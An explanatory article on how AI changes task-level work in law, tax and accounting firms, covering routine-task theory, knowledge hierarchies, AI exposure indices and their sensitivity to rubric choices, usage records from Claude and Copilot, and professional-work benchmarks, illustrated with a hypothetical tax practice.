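# Automation of Knowledge Work in Professional Services and the Partial Replacement of Routine Advice

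## Professional work as a set of tasks

Professional services firms, such as law firms, accountancies, tax practices, consultancies and financial advisers, sell expert advice and prepare the related documents. Their staff spend much of the working day reading, writing and answering questions. Large language models, which the public has been able to use since late 2022, can do some of this work. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text, and the models produce text in response to requests in ordinary language. Firms now use them to research points of law or tax, summarise documents, draft letters and answer clients' simpler questions. So far, software has taken over only some of the activities within a job and people still do the rest, so economists who study the change usually examine individual activities, or tasks, before considering whole occupations.

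### Advice and administration

In 1988 the sociologist Andrew Abbott described professional work as diagnosis (finding out what the client's problem is), inference (reasoning from the problem to a course of action) and treatment (recommending that course or carrying it out). Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues (2026), in *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms*, start from Abbott's scheme and describe the kind of firm associated with it. Professionals have considerable freedom in how they work, partners often share in running the firm, and newcomers learn by apprenticeship. Such firms have needed little capital, and they typically saw no need to systematise how they produce advice because they relied on the expertise of individual professionals.

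Advisory work consists of diagnosing, recommending and negotiating. Administrative work supports it and includes taking on new clients, keeping records, scheduling, billing and writing first drafts. Partners and administrators specialize in different work, but each does some of both. A partner sends invoices, for example, and an administrator makes a small diagnosis when deciding which caller needs the partner that day.

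Professionals draw a similar line when asked which tasks they would give to a machine. In a 2024 survey described in the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), more than 95% thought it ethical to trust AI with basic administrative tasks, but fewer than 10% would feel comfortable letting it represent clients in court or make final decisions on complex matters. Advice fell in between, with 17% of legal professionals comfortable with AI giving legal advice and 65% of tax and accounting professionals willing to accept its recommendations on tax-planning strategy. The two groups answered different questions, though, and in many places the law reserves legal advice to lawyers, so the gap may reflect professional rules as much as trust in the software.

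A hypothetical tax and accounting practice has one partner, two junior accountants and an administrator. Its clients are sole traders, families and a few small companies. In a busy week they send a hundred questions, and ninety of these are routine queries, which can be answered from known rules and a few facts about the client. Clients ask when their return is due, which receipts they have to keep, or whether the practice got their bank statement. The other ten questions are hard. One client has worked in two countries and does not know where she owes tax, two siblings want to divide a family company, and the tax authority has written to a builder to dispute a deduction.

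### Routine and non-routine tasks

Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that "every job is a bundle of tasks." A junior accountant at the practice might enter transactions, reconcile accounts, chase missing receipts, prepare returns and explain a tax bill to an upset client. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) sets out in full the economists' version of this view, in which producing anything requires a set of tasks and each task is assigned to a kind of worker or a kind of machine. New technology changes who or what does which task.

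Autor, Levy and Murnane brought this view into the study of wages and skills in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They argued that computers could do "routine" tasks, meaning those that a machine can accomplish by following explicit programmed rules. Driving through city traffic is routine to most drivers in the everyday sense, but in 2003 nobody could write down the rules for it, so they counted it as non-routine. They explained this with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 remark that "we can know more than we can tell", meaning that people do many things well without being able to state how.

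Under this test, the routine tasks in office work included record-keeping, calculation and repetitive customer service (a bank teller's, for instance). Legal writing, persuading, selling and managing others were non-routine. The paper predicted that computers would replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in non-routine ones.

A short equation carries the argument. Write R for routine labour, C for computing power, N for non-routine labour and Q for output:

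Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

Computing power can replace routine labour unit for unit, so the wage for routine work cannot stay above the price of the computing that would replace it. Non-routine labour complements both, so cheaper and more plentiful routine input makes each hour of non-routine work worth more. When bookkeeping software does the arithmetic at an accounting practice, the partner has reliable figures sooner and can advise more clients on them. The paper's example from law is the comprehensive bibliographic search, which improves the quality of legal research.

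"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" tested the prediction by matching US government descriptions of job tasks to census and survey data on who held which job from 1960 to 1998. On a scale that sets the 1960 average at 50, non-routine analytic work rose to 58.7 by 1998, and non-routine interactive work, such as managing and persuading, rose to 62.2. Routine cognitive work rose slightly in the 1960s, levelled off in the 1970s and then fell to 44.4. The shifts were largest in the industries that computerised fastest. This is a correlation, but the study also tested two other explanations, rising education and the entry of more women into the workforce, and found the same shifts within education groups and within each sex. Almost half of the estimated effect on demand for college-educated workers came from changes in tasks within occupations whose names stayed the same.

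### Why language models blur the split

The 2003 classification was based on the limits of software at the time. The paper acknowledged this, stating that computers did "not (yet)" lend themselves to flexible, creative or complex communication tasks. A footnote mentioned neural networks, the programs that learn to recognise patterns and that now include language models, but added that they had played little part in the computer revolution up to then.

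A language model can learn to write a client letter without being programmed with the rules for a good one. In training, it adjusts itself to predict how a vast number of texts continue, and it picks up regularities that no one has spelled out. Autor and Thompson regard this as the main difference between AI and earlier machines, and they judge that AI has "arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox". They point out that a conventional diagnostic program that works from ten variables will never discover that an eleventh matters, whereas a learning system can. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make a similar point about legal briefs in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. There is no single best way to write a brief, so software that could only follow prescribed steps could not do the task, but a system that learns from examples can at least help.

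Professional firms were using machine learning before they adopted language models. Faulconbridge and colleagues explain that people label examples of a break clause (a term that lets one side end a contract early), and the software then finds such clauses in a large bundle of contracts. A generative model can also draft a letter explaining the clause to the client, and a lawyer or client can ask for one without technical training.

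In a practice, the change appears first in the questions that look easiest. A program could have applied the rule behind a filing deadline decades ago, but it could not have handled a client's email that mentions the deadline in its third paragraph, misnames the form and attaches a photograph of a receipt. By the 2003 test, reading that email was non-routine work, even though answering it only required looking up a date. Language models can now often read the email and find the date.

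Because AI systems are not bound by rules, they are less dependable than older software. A spreadsheet applies a formula the same way every time, and an accountant can inspect it. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that AI is therefore less trustworthy when it acts alone, and that in many jobs it will work better as a collaborator than as a substitute. A tool can be useful as an aid long before it is almost flawless, as automation requires. Their argument is strong for tasks where errors are serious and hard to spot, but weaker as a forecast because it depends on how reliable the systems are at the time. Autor and Thompson recall that in chess and Go, teams of humans and machines beat either alone only briefly, after which the machines did better without human help.

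They also hold that AI systems can almost never explain their acquired tacit knowledge to people. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports an experiment that narrows this claim. Language models extracted unstated know-how from expert mathematics tutors' conversations and put it into words. Novices who trained on the result came significantly closer to the experts, and the models' explanations were more useful than those the experts gave of their own methods. But the know-how came from records of human behaviour, and tutoring is quite different from tax advice, so it remains unclear whether a model can explain its own judgement on a client's case.

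If software is no longer limited to tasks with explicit rules, another way of sorting tasks is needed. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, proposes four dimensions: how much knowledge a task requires, how clear its goal is, how far it depends on other tasks, and how much context it needs. A task is complex if it is demanding on at least three of these. The deadline question is simple by this test. The work on the siblings' company is demanding on all four dimensions, because it requires knowledge of tax and company law, depends on a valuation, requires an understanding of the family's history, and has to begin by establishing what each sibling wants.

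### The firm as a knowledge hierarchy

Professional firms separated common questions from rare ones long before any of this software existed. The economist Luis Garicano gave the standard account in 2000, calling this arrangement a knowledge hierarchy. Because knowledge is hard to acquire and some problems come up far more often than others, it makes sense for junior staff to learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to someone who knows more. That person sees only the exceptions, from many juniors, and so makes full use of knowledge that any one junior would rarely need. Each handover takes up two people's time, which limits how much is worth passing on. The easier it is to ask rather than learn, the less juniors need to know themselves.

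A hypothetical practice receives a hundred questions. Ninety are simple and take ten minutes each to answer, and ten are hard and take an hour each. A partner who answered them all would spend twenty-five hours, fifteen of them on the simple questions. If juniors answer the simple questions and take five minutes to explain each hard one to the partner, the partner's load drops to just under eleven hours. The fifteen hours of simple work move to the juniors, whose time costs less.

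Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, used data on the earnings and organisation of US lawyers to estimate that organising work as a hierarchy raised production by at least 30% compared with lawyers who do not divide it that way. The estimate depends on the economic model they fitted to the data being roughly right, but it suggests that a large part of a law firm's output comes from how it routes problems among its lawyers.

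A language model can sit between the junior and the partner in this arrangement. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) ranks problems by difficulty from 0 to 1. The junior solves problems up to a level x, the AI gives guidance on those between x and its own limit r, and a human expert handles those above r. Using a single scale is a simplification. Faulconbridge and colleagues cite research on a "jagged frontier", where machine learning does surprisingly well at some tasks that seem to need a human and surprisingly badly at others that look easy. A partner who assumes that the software can handle every question below a certain difficulty will therefore sometimes be wrong.

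### Exposure, use and job loss

Public discussion often treats five different things as one. The practice supplies an example of each.

| Term | Meaning | Example at the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | AI could speed up the task at equal quality | A model could draft replies to deadline questions in seconds, whether or not the practice has one |
| Use | People at work turn to AI for the task | A junior puts clients' questions into a chatbot and edits the replies |
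| Automation | The machine does the task and a person does not | Software answers deadline questions overnight, and no one at the practice reads the replies first |
| Augmentation | A person still does the task, with the machine's help | The partner has a model list the relevant treaty rules, then decides where the client owes tax |
| Job loss | The firm employs fewer people | A junior leaves and the practice does not hire another |

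Firms may not automate a task even when it is highly exposed to automation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that exposure measures cover whether a task can feasibly be automated and leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine whether and how fast firms adopt the technology. The practice might still have its juniors answer the deadline questions because its insurer requires it, or because clients like to hear a familiar voice.

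Using AI for a task can mean automation or augmentation, and the difference often depends on whether a person checks the output. Faulconbridge and colleagues borrow a scheme from the management scholar Ethan Mollick, who separates "Just Me" tasks, which people do entirely themselves, from delegated tasks, where they check the AI's work carefully, and automated tasks, where they do not check it. In the table's terms, a delegated reply to a client counts as augmentation because a person reviews it before it goes out.

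Automating some of a job's tasks does not determine whether employment in that job rises or falls. Autor and Thompson report that computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks after 1980, but employment fell among accounting clerks and grew among inventory clerks. Augmentation does not guarantee higher pay either. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu and colleagues warn against applying the term "augmentation" to every technology that works alongside people, because a tool that makes workers faster at some of their tasks can lower their wages if customers do not want much more of what those tasks produce. If the practice's juniors prepare returns in half the time and its clients still need one return a year, the practice has fewer hours of work to pay for.

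The Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company sells software to lawyers and accountants, surveyed 1,514 legal, tax, risk and government professionals in 27 countries in October and November 2025. Of these, 40% said their organisation was using generative AI, up from 22% a year before, and more than half used public tools such as ChatGPT for work themselves. Among those who used generative AI, 82% did so at least weekly. In tax and accounting, 69% of users applied the tools to tax research, and 53% each to tax advice, bookkeeping and preparing returns. Only 15% of respondents worked in organisations with agentic AI, which carries out several steps of a task without step-by-step instruction, though another 53% said theirs was planning or considering it. The institute screened out people unfamiliar with AI, which probably inflates the results. However, organisational use nearly doubled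 in the year before the survey and is probably higher still in late 2026.

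## How exposure studies rate a task

Most exposure studies cover a whole workforce and start from a list of tasks. In the United States the list is O\*NET, a government database that describes about a thousand occupations, each with around twenty short statements of what its workers do. A rater, either a person or a language model, reads each statement and judges whether AI could make the task much faster. The researchers turn these judgements into numbers and combine them into a score for each occupation. Each step involves a choice, and some change the final count of exposed workers by tens of millions.

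### The test and the four classes

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the rubric that most later work uses or adapts. A task counts as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs for it at equal quality. Quality is equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The rater imagines a worker of average skill who has a laptop and the usual office software.

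"GPTs are GPTs" calls its 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". The paper uses 50% because raters found it easy to apply, and it sets the threshold fairly high because real time savings were expected to fall short of the estimates.

| Class | Condition | Example at the tax practice |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI cannot halve the time, or it would lower the quality | Sitting down with an upset client to explain a tax bill |
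| E1 | A general chatbot alone can halve the time | Drafting a reply to a question about a deadline |
| E2 | A chatbot alone cannot, but extra software built on it could | Answering a question from the practice's own client files |
| E3 | A model that also handles images could | Copying figures from photographed receipts |

Eloundou and colleagues merged E2 and E3 in their analysis. E2, or integration-dependent exposure, means that the model saves time only if someone connects it to other software or to the firm's own data.

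The rubric assumed a 2023 chatbot that could take in about 2,000 words of text and knew nothing from the past year unless the user supplied it. Summarising a long lease counted as E2 because the lease would not fit. Two of the rubric's worked examples bear on professional work. Negotiating a contract was E2, on the reasoning that each side could write down its position and a model could help resolve the dispute, although many people would have to adopt the tool. Prescribing medication was also E2, although a human would still have to make the final decision.

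### Who assigns the labels

Human raters and an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, applied the rubric to O\*NET's 19,265 tasks. The human raters were the authors and contractors who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. They mostly labelled general work activities, usually without knowing which occupations these belonged to. This caused some odd results, since the activity "execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who hands over banknotes and an online merchant who sends a confirmation email. GPT-4 saw each task together with its occupation. The authors acknowledge that people who do the jobs would have given better labels.

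The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks when judging whether a chatbot alone could halve the time a task takes. Each said yes for only about one task in seven, and two raters who picked that many tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their labels was 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when exposure through extra software also counted. Averaging the labels over whole occupations brought the two sets closer still, so an occupation's average is more dependable than the label on any one of its tasks.

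The wording of the prompt also affects the ratings. When Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4 a slightly different version of the rubric, the average occupation score fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

Ratings from newer models still vary with the model and the prompt. According to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), Yin and colleagues gave the 2023 rubric to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and the models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels. The average exposure they found ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how far workers could delegate tasks to AI agents, models gave noticeably different ratings when they received 25 tasks at once instead of one, so the study went back to one at a time. Adding a standard opening instruction that described the model as a coding agent with tools raised its average rating for the same tasks from 1.33 to 1.64.

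*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) averages eight models' scores because the models disagree about absolute levels. A different rubric can also reduce disagreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* has models judge whether an AI system could learn a task through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Three models' task scores correlated at between 0.87 and 0.90. Agreement of this kind shows that the instructions leave little room for interpretation, but the answers could still be wrong, since models trained on similar text may share the same mistaken idea of what an accountant does.

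### From labels to a score

To score an occupation, researchers give each task a value β: 0 for E0, 1 for E1, and a number δ between 0 and 1 for E2 and E3. They then add up the values, weighting each task by its share π of working time:

score = π₁β₁ + π₂β₂ + π₃β₃ + …

Suppose an accountant at the hypothetical tax practice divides the week among three tasks.

| Task | Share of time | Class | Contribution to the score |
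|---|---|---|---|
| Answering client emails | 40% | E1 | 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 |
| Preparing returns in the firm's software | 35% | E2 | 0.35 × δ |
| Negotiating with the tax office | 25% | E0 | 0.25 × 0 = 0 |

The score is 0.40 + 0.35δ. That makes 0.40 if δ is 0, 0.575 if δ is ½, and 0.75 if δ is 1.

δ is the credit a task gets today for a time saving that depends on software the firm does not have. Eloundou and colleagues reported all three versions and used ½ for their main results because such software takes additional investment. The ½ is not an estimate of the probability that anyone will build it. Setting δ at 0 is appropriate for judging what the accountant could do now with an ordinary chatbot. A value near 1 suits a ten-year plan better, because software firms will have had time to build the connections.

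The choice matters most when a study uses a cutoff. Studies commonly classify an occupation as exposed if it scores above 0.5, and the accountant's score passes 0.5 once δ exceeds about 0.29.

Weights have a smaller effect in this example. The 2023 study had no data on working time, so most of its results give the tasks that O\*NET marks as "core" twice the weight of supplemental ones. If emails and returns are core and negotiation is supplemental, the accountant scores 0.60 at δ = ½. With equal weights, the score is exactly 0.50, just short of the threshold.

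The score can be higher or lower than the share of hours saved. Halving the time spent on emails would free 20% of the accountant's week, not 40%. Savings below the threshold don't count, so if AI cut the time for every task in the practice by 40%, each task would be E0 and the score would be zero, even though the staff would have two days a week to spare.

### The 2023 ratings and their long use

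On the main measure, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on δ, the weight given to tasks that are exposed only with extra software. By the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, but the share rose to 49% when tasks exposed through any conceivable extra software counted in full.

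These ratings are more than three years old and describe a kind of chatbot that hardly anyone uses now, but economists still rely on them. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), a study of working conditions, uses the GPT-4 ratings as its main measure of exposure to language models. *Execution and Evaluation* (July 2026), a study of labour demand, uses them alongside newer scores.

Ratings from early 2023 are still useful for some kinds of research. An economist studying whether exposed occupations lost jobs after ChatGPT appeared needs a measure that later events have not influenced, and these ratings come close. *Execution and Evaluation* notes that its own scores, which a 2026 model produced, reflect what AI can do in 2026 and so cannot stand in for initial exposure. However, the 2023 ratings are out of date as a description of current AI, because models can now read documents far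 longer than 2,000 words, look things up on the web and operate other programs.

### The MIT index of November 2026

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, built a replacement at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that they can rerun as systems change. They had already argued, in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), that a rating should rest on documents a reader can check and not only on a model's general estimate of a job's exposure.

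They kept the halving test and the four classes but replaced the imagined chatbot with a 2026 agent that plans several steps ahead, browses the web, fills in forms, and works in ordinary office programs with the worker's own login. It has no custom connection to the firm's systems. This changes the boundary between E1 and E2. If the practice's tax software runs in a web browser, the agent might be able to prepare a return there without any new software, and the accountant would score 0.75 whatever the value of δ. If the slow part is getting reliable data out of the firm's internal records, the task stays in E2.

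The index covers 18,796 pairs of an occupation and a task. For each pair, a search program retrieves up to five relevant passages from about 53,500 news articles and research abstracts. Seven language models then read the task, the passages and six facts about working conditions in the occupation, such as how often people talk face to face and how much exactness matters. Each model splits the task into two to five subtasks, labels them, and gives the whole task the label of the subtask that takes up most of the time. Other researchers can repeat the exercise because all seven models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

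That last rule keeps a mostly personal task from being rated as exposed just because it includes a little drafting. Presenting a case to a judge and jury was E2 in the 2023 ratings but is E0 in the new index, as is negotiating a bargaining agreement. Preparing legal briefs moved to a higher exposure rating, from E2 to E1.

Mouchel and colleagues publish both a plain average of the seven models' ratings and a calibrated version. For the calibrated version, they weighted the models so that the combined scores would match records of what people use Claude, Anthropic's model, to do as closely as possible. Only 7.6% of the matched tasks had any recorded use, so scores near zero fit best, and about half of the total weight went to the model with the lowest ratings. The usage records also leave out every task that GPT-4 had put in E0 in 2023, so the calibrated version still depends on some of the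 judgements it was meant to improve on. They recommend the plain average for readers who want to know what AI can do, rather than what Claude's customers do with it.

The new index predicts which tasks have recorded use better than the 2023 ratings do. Among tasks not used for fitting, a task with recorded use outranked one without 77% of the time under the 2023 ratings and 79% to 82% of the time under the different versions of the new scores. Part of that gain comes from having finer scores. The difference is clearer among tasks that the 2023 ratings had already marked as exposed, where the old ratings did little better than chance, at 54%, and the new ones reached 64% to 67%. However, no one with experience of the occupations has checked the labels. The seven models are also fairly small, and they were judging what much larger systems can do, which may have made them too cautious.

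### What δ does to the count

Mouchel and colleagues also recalculated the number of exposed workers for five values of δ. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5, based on employment figures from May 2021.

| δ | 2023 ratings | MIT index, plain average | MIT index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
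| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Under the 2023 ratings, the count rises from 5.5 million workers (about 4%) to 74.1 million (about 57%), even though every label stays the same. The MIT figures move less because the newer models put between 12% and 24% of tasks in E2 or E3, the classes that δ affects, compared with 41% for GPT-4. However, six of the seven newer models put more tasks in E1, the class for direct exposure, than GPT-4 did.

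Whether the 2023 study exaggerated therefore depends on δ, the credit given for software that does not yet exist. At the usual δ of ½, the calibrated index counts six million fewer exposed workers than the old ratings, but at 0 it counts three million more. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that the right value is a judgement about the purpose of the index and that no evidence about AI can settle it. That seems right for a measure of what AI can do today, but evidence on how quickly firms connect models to their systems would still help someone choosing δ for a forecast.

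The instructions to the models matter about as much. Without the retrieved passages, the facts about working conditions, and the subtask procedure, the plain average gave 69.0 million exposed workers at δ = ½ instead of 39.0 million. All three were removed together, so the comparison cannot show which one lowered the count.

### How wording can settle the answer for professionals

Lawyers, auditors and tax advisers do some work that only a person with the right licence may approve. Whether a study rates this work as exposed can depend on a few words in its rubric.

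*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) measured exposure in about 9.4 million US job advertisements. One language model extracted the tasks from each advertisement and another sorted them into E0, E1 and E2. The second model's instructions listed work that "must be E0", including hands-on care, repairs and "credential-bound decisions". The 2023 rubric, by contrast, rated a doctor's prescription E2 even though a human had to make the decision. The rubrics differ on whether a rule that reserves a decision to a licensed person should lower a task's exposure rating, not on what the software can do.

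The rater's judgment can change the accountant's score considerably, even when the accountant's week and the technology stay the same. If the rater treats preparing returns as credential-bound because a licensed accountant has to approve each one, the 35% of the week that was in E2 moves to E0, and the score is 0.40 for every value of δ. If the rater instead follows the 2023 example on negotiation and puts the talks with the tax office in E2, the score becomes 0.40 + 0.60δ, which is 0.70 at the usual δ of ½ and 1.00 if δ is 1.

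If the law forbids a firm to let software make a decision, an index that ignores the law will overstate how far the firm can automate. But most of the time spent on a licensed decision usually goes to reading, calculation and drafting, and a model may halve that time even if a professional still has to sign. A rule that sets the whole task to E0 misses this saving. Rating the preparation and the approval separately is better for a measure meant to describe the speed of work. The MIT rubric partly addresses this, because it treats regulated sign-off as a reason for E0 only where the sign-off has to happen in person.

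Eloundou and colleagues noticed that both people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks where a rule or custom calls for human judgement, and tasks where several people would have to change their habits before AI could help. Much professional advice fits both descriptions.

The effect on broad rankings is probably modest. Wang and colleagues averaged their scores by occupation and found a high correlation with the 2023 ratings. But a correlation across hundreds of occupations, most of which require no licence, can stay high even if the scores of a few licensed professions change a lot.

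### The ILO's index

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, used a different method. In *Generative AI and jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) started from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's classification of occupations. They surveyed 1,640 workers, who gave 52,558 ratings of how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed the scores, and an AI model then used the results to predict scores for other tasks. The index sorts exposed occupations into four levels, called gradients. According to the summary by Párraga Pérez (2025), *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, about a quarter of the world's workers are in jobs with some exposure, and 3.3% are in the highest level.

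Asking workers addresses a weakness that Eloundou and colleagues admitted in their own study, whose raters mostly knew AI better than they knew the jobs. But the ratings then record what workers in one country believe AI can do, and many of them may never have tried it on the task. The ILO's quarter is close to the 28% of US workers who score above 0.5 on the 2023 ratings at δ = ½ only by coincidence. The ILO figure concerns potential for automation and includes jobs with low exposure, while the US figure concerns whether AI could halve the time a task takes and excludes those jobs.

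### What a policymaker can use the scores for

A labour ministry with a limited budget can use exposure scores to decide which occupations to study first. For this it needs a rough ranking more than exact scores, and the ranking is more stable. When δ is ½ or above, the calibrated MIT index and the 2023 ratings rank occupations similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation drops to 0.54 if only direct exposure counts, so a ministry should check whether its list changes with δ before acting on it.

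Counts of exposed workers need more care, because they can determine who gets help. If a government offered retraining to everyone in an occupation that scores above 0.5, the accountant in the example would qualify with δ at ½ but not at 0. The choice of index also affects how the money is split between low-paid and high-paid workers. Mouchel and colleagues found that 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of US workers are above that threshold under the 2023 ratings but only 0.5% under their calibrated index, while the share of the highest-paid fifth rises from 34% to 38%. They suggest that anyone offering an index for policy use should state such choices and publish the results under the alternatives, which a ministry could reasonably require.

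The scores don't show how many jobs will disappear, and the ILO warns that they "should not be used to forecast job losses" (quoted in the Daily Tribune's *ILO flags limits of AI job exposure data*, 2026). The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), the research brief behind that article, notes that the available indices vary widely with the method. In its announcement of the brief, the ILO recommends reading the indices together with data on employment, wages and moves between jobs.

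Workers use AI even for some tasks with low scores. The MIT study's sample includes 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use, and the calibrated index puts 304 of them, nearly a quarter, in E0. Many of these tasks involve some writing, such as a nurse's notes on a patient, but another part of the task takes longest. AI can help with the writing without halving the time the whole task takes.

A ministry that wants to follow exposure over time should compare releases of the same index. The gap between the 2023 ratings and the MIT index reflects a new rubric, new models and new instructions as well as better AI, and nobody can separate their effects afterwards. The task lists come from O\*NET, which surveys each occupation again only about every five years, as Wang and colleagues point out, and its description of the job stays fixed in between. *Execution and Evaluation* reports a correlation of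 0.996 between one measure of task content in the 2021 edition of the database and the same measure in the 2026 edition. Either most jobs have barely changed since ChatGPT appeared, or the database has not yet recorded the change.

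## What usage records and tests of real work show

An exposure rating is an opinion about what AI could do. Researchers can check it by studying records of what people already ask AI systems to do, or by giving the systems real work and grading the results.

### Observed exposure

Anthropic combined the O\*NET task list, its own usage records and the 2023 exposure ratings into a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if the 2023 raters judged it feasible (any class except E0) and work-related use of Claude for that task reached a minimum level.

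Anthropic then looks at how people use Claude for the task. Automated use, as when a firm's software sends requests to Claude without anyone typing them, gets full weight. Assisted use, in which a person works through the task with Claude, gets half. The occupation's score is an average over its tasks:

observed exposure = π₁u₁a₁ + π₂u₂a₂ + π₃u₃a₃ + …

Here π is again the task's share of working time, u is 1 if the task meets both conditions and 0 otherwise, and a is 1 for automated use and ½ for assisted use.

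The accountant at the hypothetical tax practice, who spends 40% of the week on client emails and 35% on returns, scored 0.575 on the usual version of the 2023 measure. Suppose Claude's records include plenty of assisted work on emails but too little on returns to reach the minimum. The accountant's observed exposure is then 0.40 × ½ = 0.20. If firms later automate both tasks, it rises to 0.75. It cannot go higher because the accountant spends the rest of the week negotiating with the tax office, a task in E0.

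The gap is just as wide across the economy. In computing and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were rated in 2023 as within reach of a language model, but Claude covers only 33%. Computer programmers have the highest score of any occupation, at 75%. Customer service representatives come second, data entry keyers reach 67%, and financial analysts are also near the top. About 30% of US workers score zero because their tasks rarely appear in the records.

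### What Claude's records leave out

The measure is partly circular because it depends on the 2023 ratings it is supposed to test. Anthropic leaves out any task rated E0, no matter how often people use Claude for it. The measure can therefore show that a 2023 rating was too high, but not that it was too low. The filter removes little so far, since E0 tasks account for only 3% of Claude use. It will matter more as AI improves, because new uses are likely to appear among the tasks that a 2023 chatbot could not do.

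The records also come from only one company's products. People in computing hold about 4% of US jobs but account for roughly 30% of Claude use. If the staff of a tax practice use ChatGPT or a specialist research service that doesn't run on Claude, their use won't appear in the records. An occupation can therefore score low because its workers avoid AI or because they use another company's products.

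The records also don't show who is asking. Anthropic found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Many of these people were presumably doing their own taxes. Counting only work-related use removes some of them, but a sole trader who asks about her business's deductions still looks like an accountant at work. Her question may affect her accounting firm more than anything the firm's own staff do with Claude, because it could replace one she would otherwise have sent there.

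In *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built a measure that does not depend on the 2023 ratings. They sorted 200,000 conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot by work activity, recording what the user was trying to do separately from what the chatbot did. For example, when a client asks how to fill in a form, the client is doing paperwork and the chatbot is explaining and advising. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap.

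The score for an occupation combines how often people use Copilot for its activities, how often Copilot completes them, and how much of each activity Copilot can handle. Office support, sales and computing occupations score high. But the records come from a single platform and include people's private questions as well as their work. The conversations date from 2024, before AI agents were common.

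### The newest index and its survey

Anthropic publishes its usage records in the Economic Index, a series last updated in June 2026. By then many Claude sessions had become long tasks that the model carried out largely by itself. Work conversations in the chat and office products most often produced documents and reports (20%), followed by explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%).

The new edition also shows that how much people delegate depends on the product they use. In the chat and office products, the median conversation that produced an article or blog post took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, a tool for programmers, the median session of this kind had one human prompt. In the January edition, Anthropic found that assisted use made up just over half of conversations on Claude's website, while automated use dominated requests from other software. Because observed exposure gives assisted use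 half weight, an occupation's score can rise when its members switch products, even if they do the same work.

In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying users, and it linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions. Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. Their estimates were higher in occupations with more observed exposure, but consistently above the observed figures and below the 2023 ratings. To explain these differences, Anthropic suggests that people do only some of the tasks listed for their occupation, and that the survey mostly reaches those who use AI a lot.

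People with at least 15 years' experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. Experienced workers may have a better idea of what their jobs require, or they may do harder tasks than beginners. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and knowledge of the situation. Nearly six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do more of their work within a year.

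The respondents differ from the general workforce. About 30% work in computing and 23% in management, only 12% are women, and Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions. Their answers are more useful for comparing groups of Claude users than for estimating how much of an ordinary accountant's job AI can do.

### Tests against professionals' work

A test of performance can include tasks for which nobody yet uses AI, and it can give models from different companies the same work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three such tests: OpenAI's GDPval, the Remote Labor Index, and Mercor's APEX-Agents. Mercor, a company that hires experts to write and grade AI tests, has since added a fourth, APEX-Accounting. The table gives the latest scores, and those for the two APEX tests come from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

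| Test | Work | Who grades it | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | Experts, who compare it with a professional's work | 86.0% on the public tasks |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly visual | Experts, who compare it with a professional's work | 15.8% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | A language model with a checklist | 75.5% |
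| APEX-Accounting | Bookkeeping and month-end accounts | A language model with a checklist | 61.8% |

To build its GDPval test, OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US output and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers. Experienced professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and produced a reference answer for each task. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. Graders from the same field then compare the professional's answer with the AI model's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

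One task resembles the routine queries at the tax practice. A government service representative has to look up rules online and email an answer to an inquiry about the Thrift Savings Plan, a US retirement scheme.

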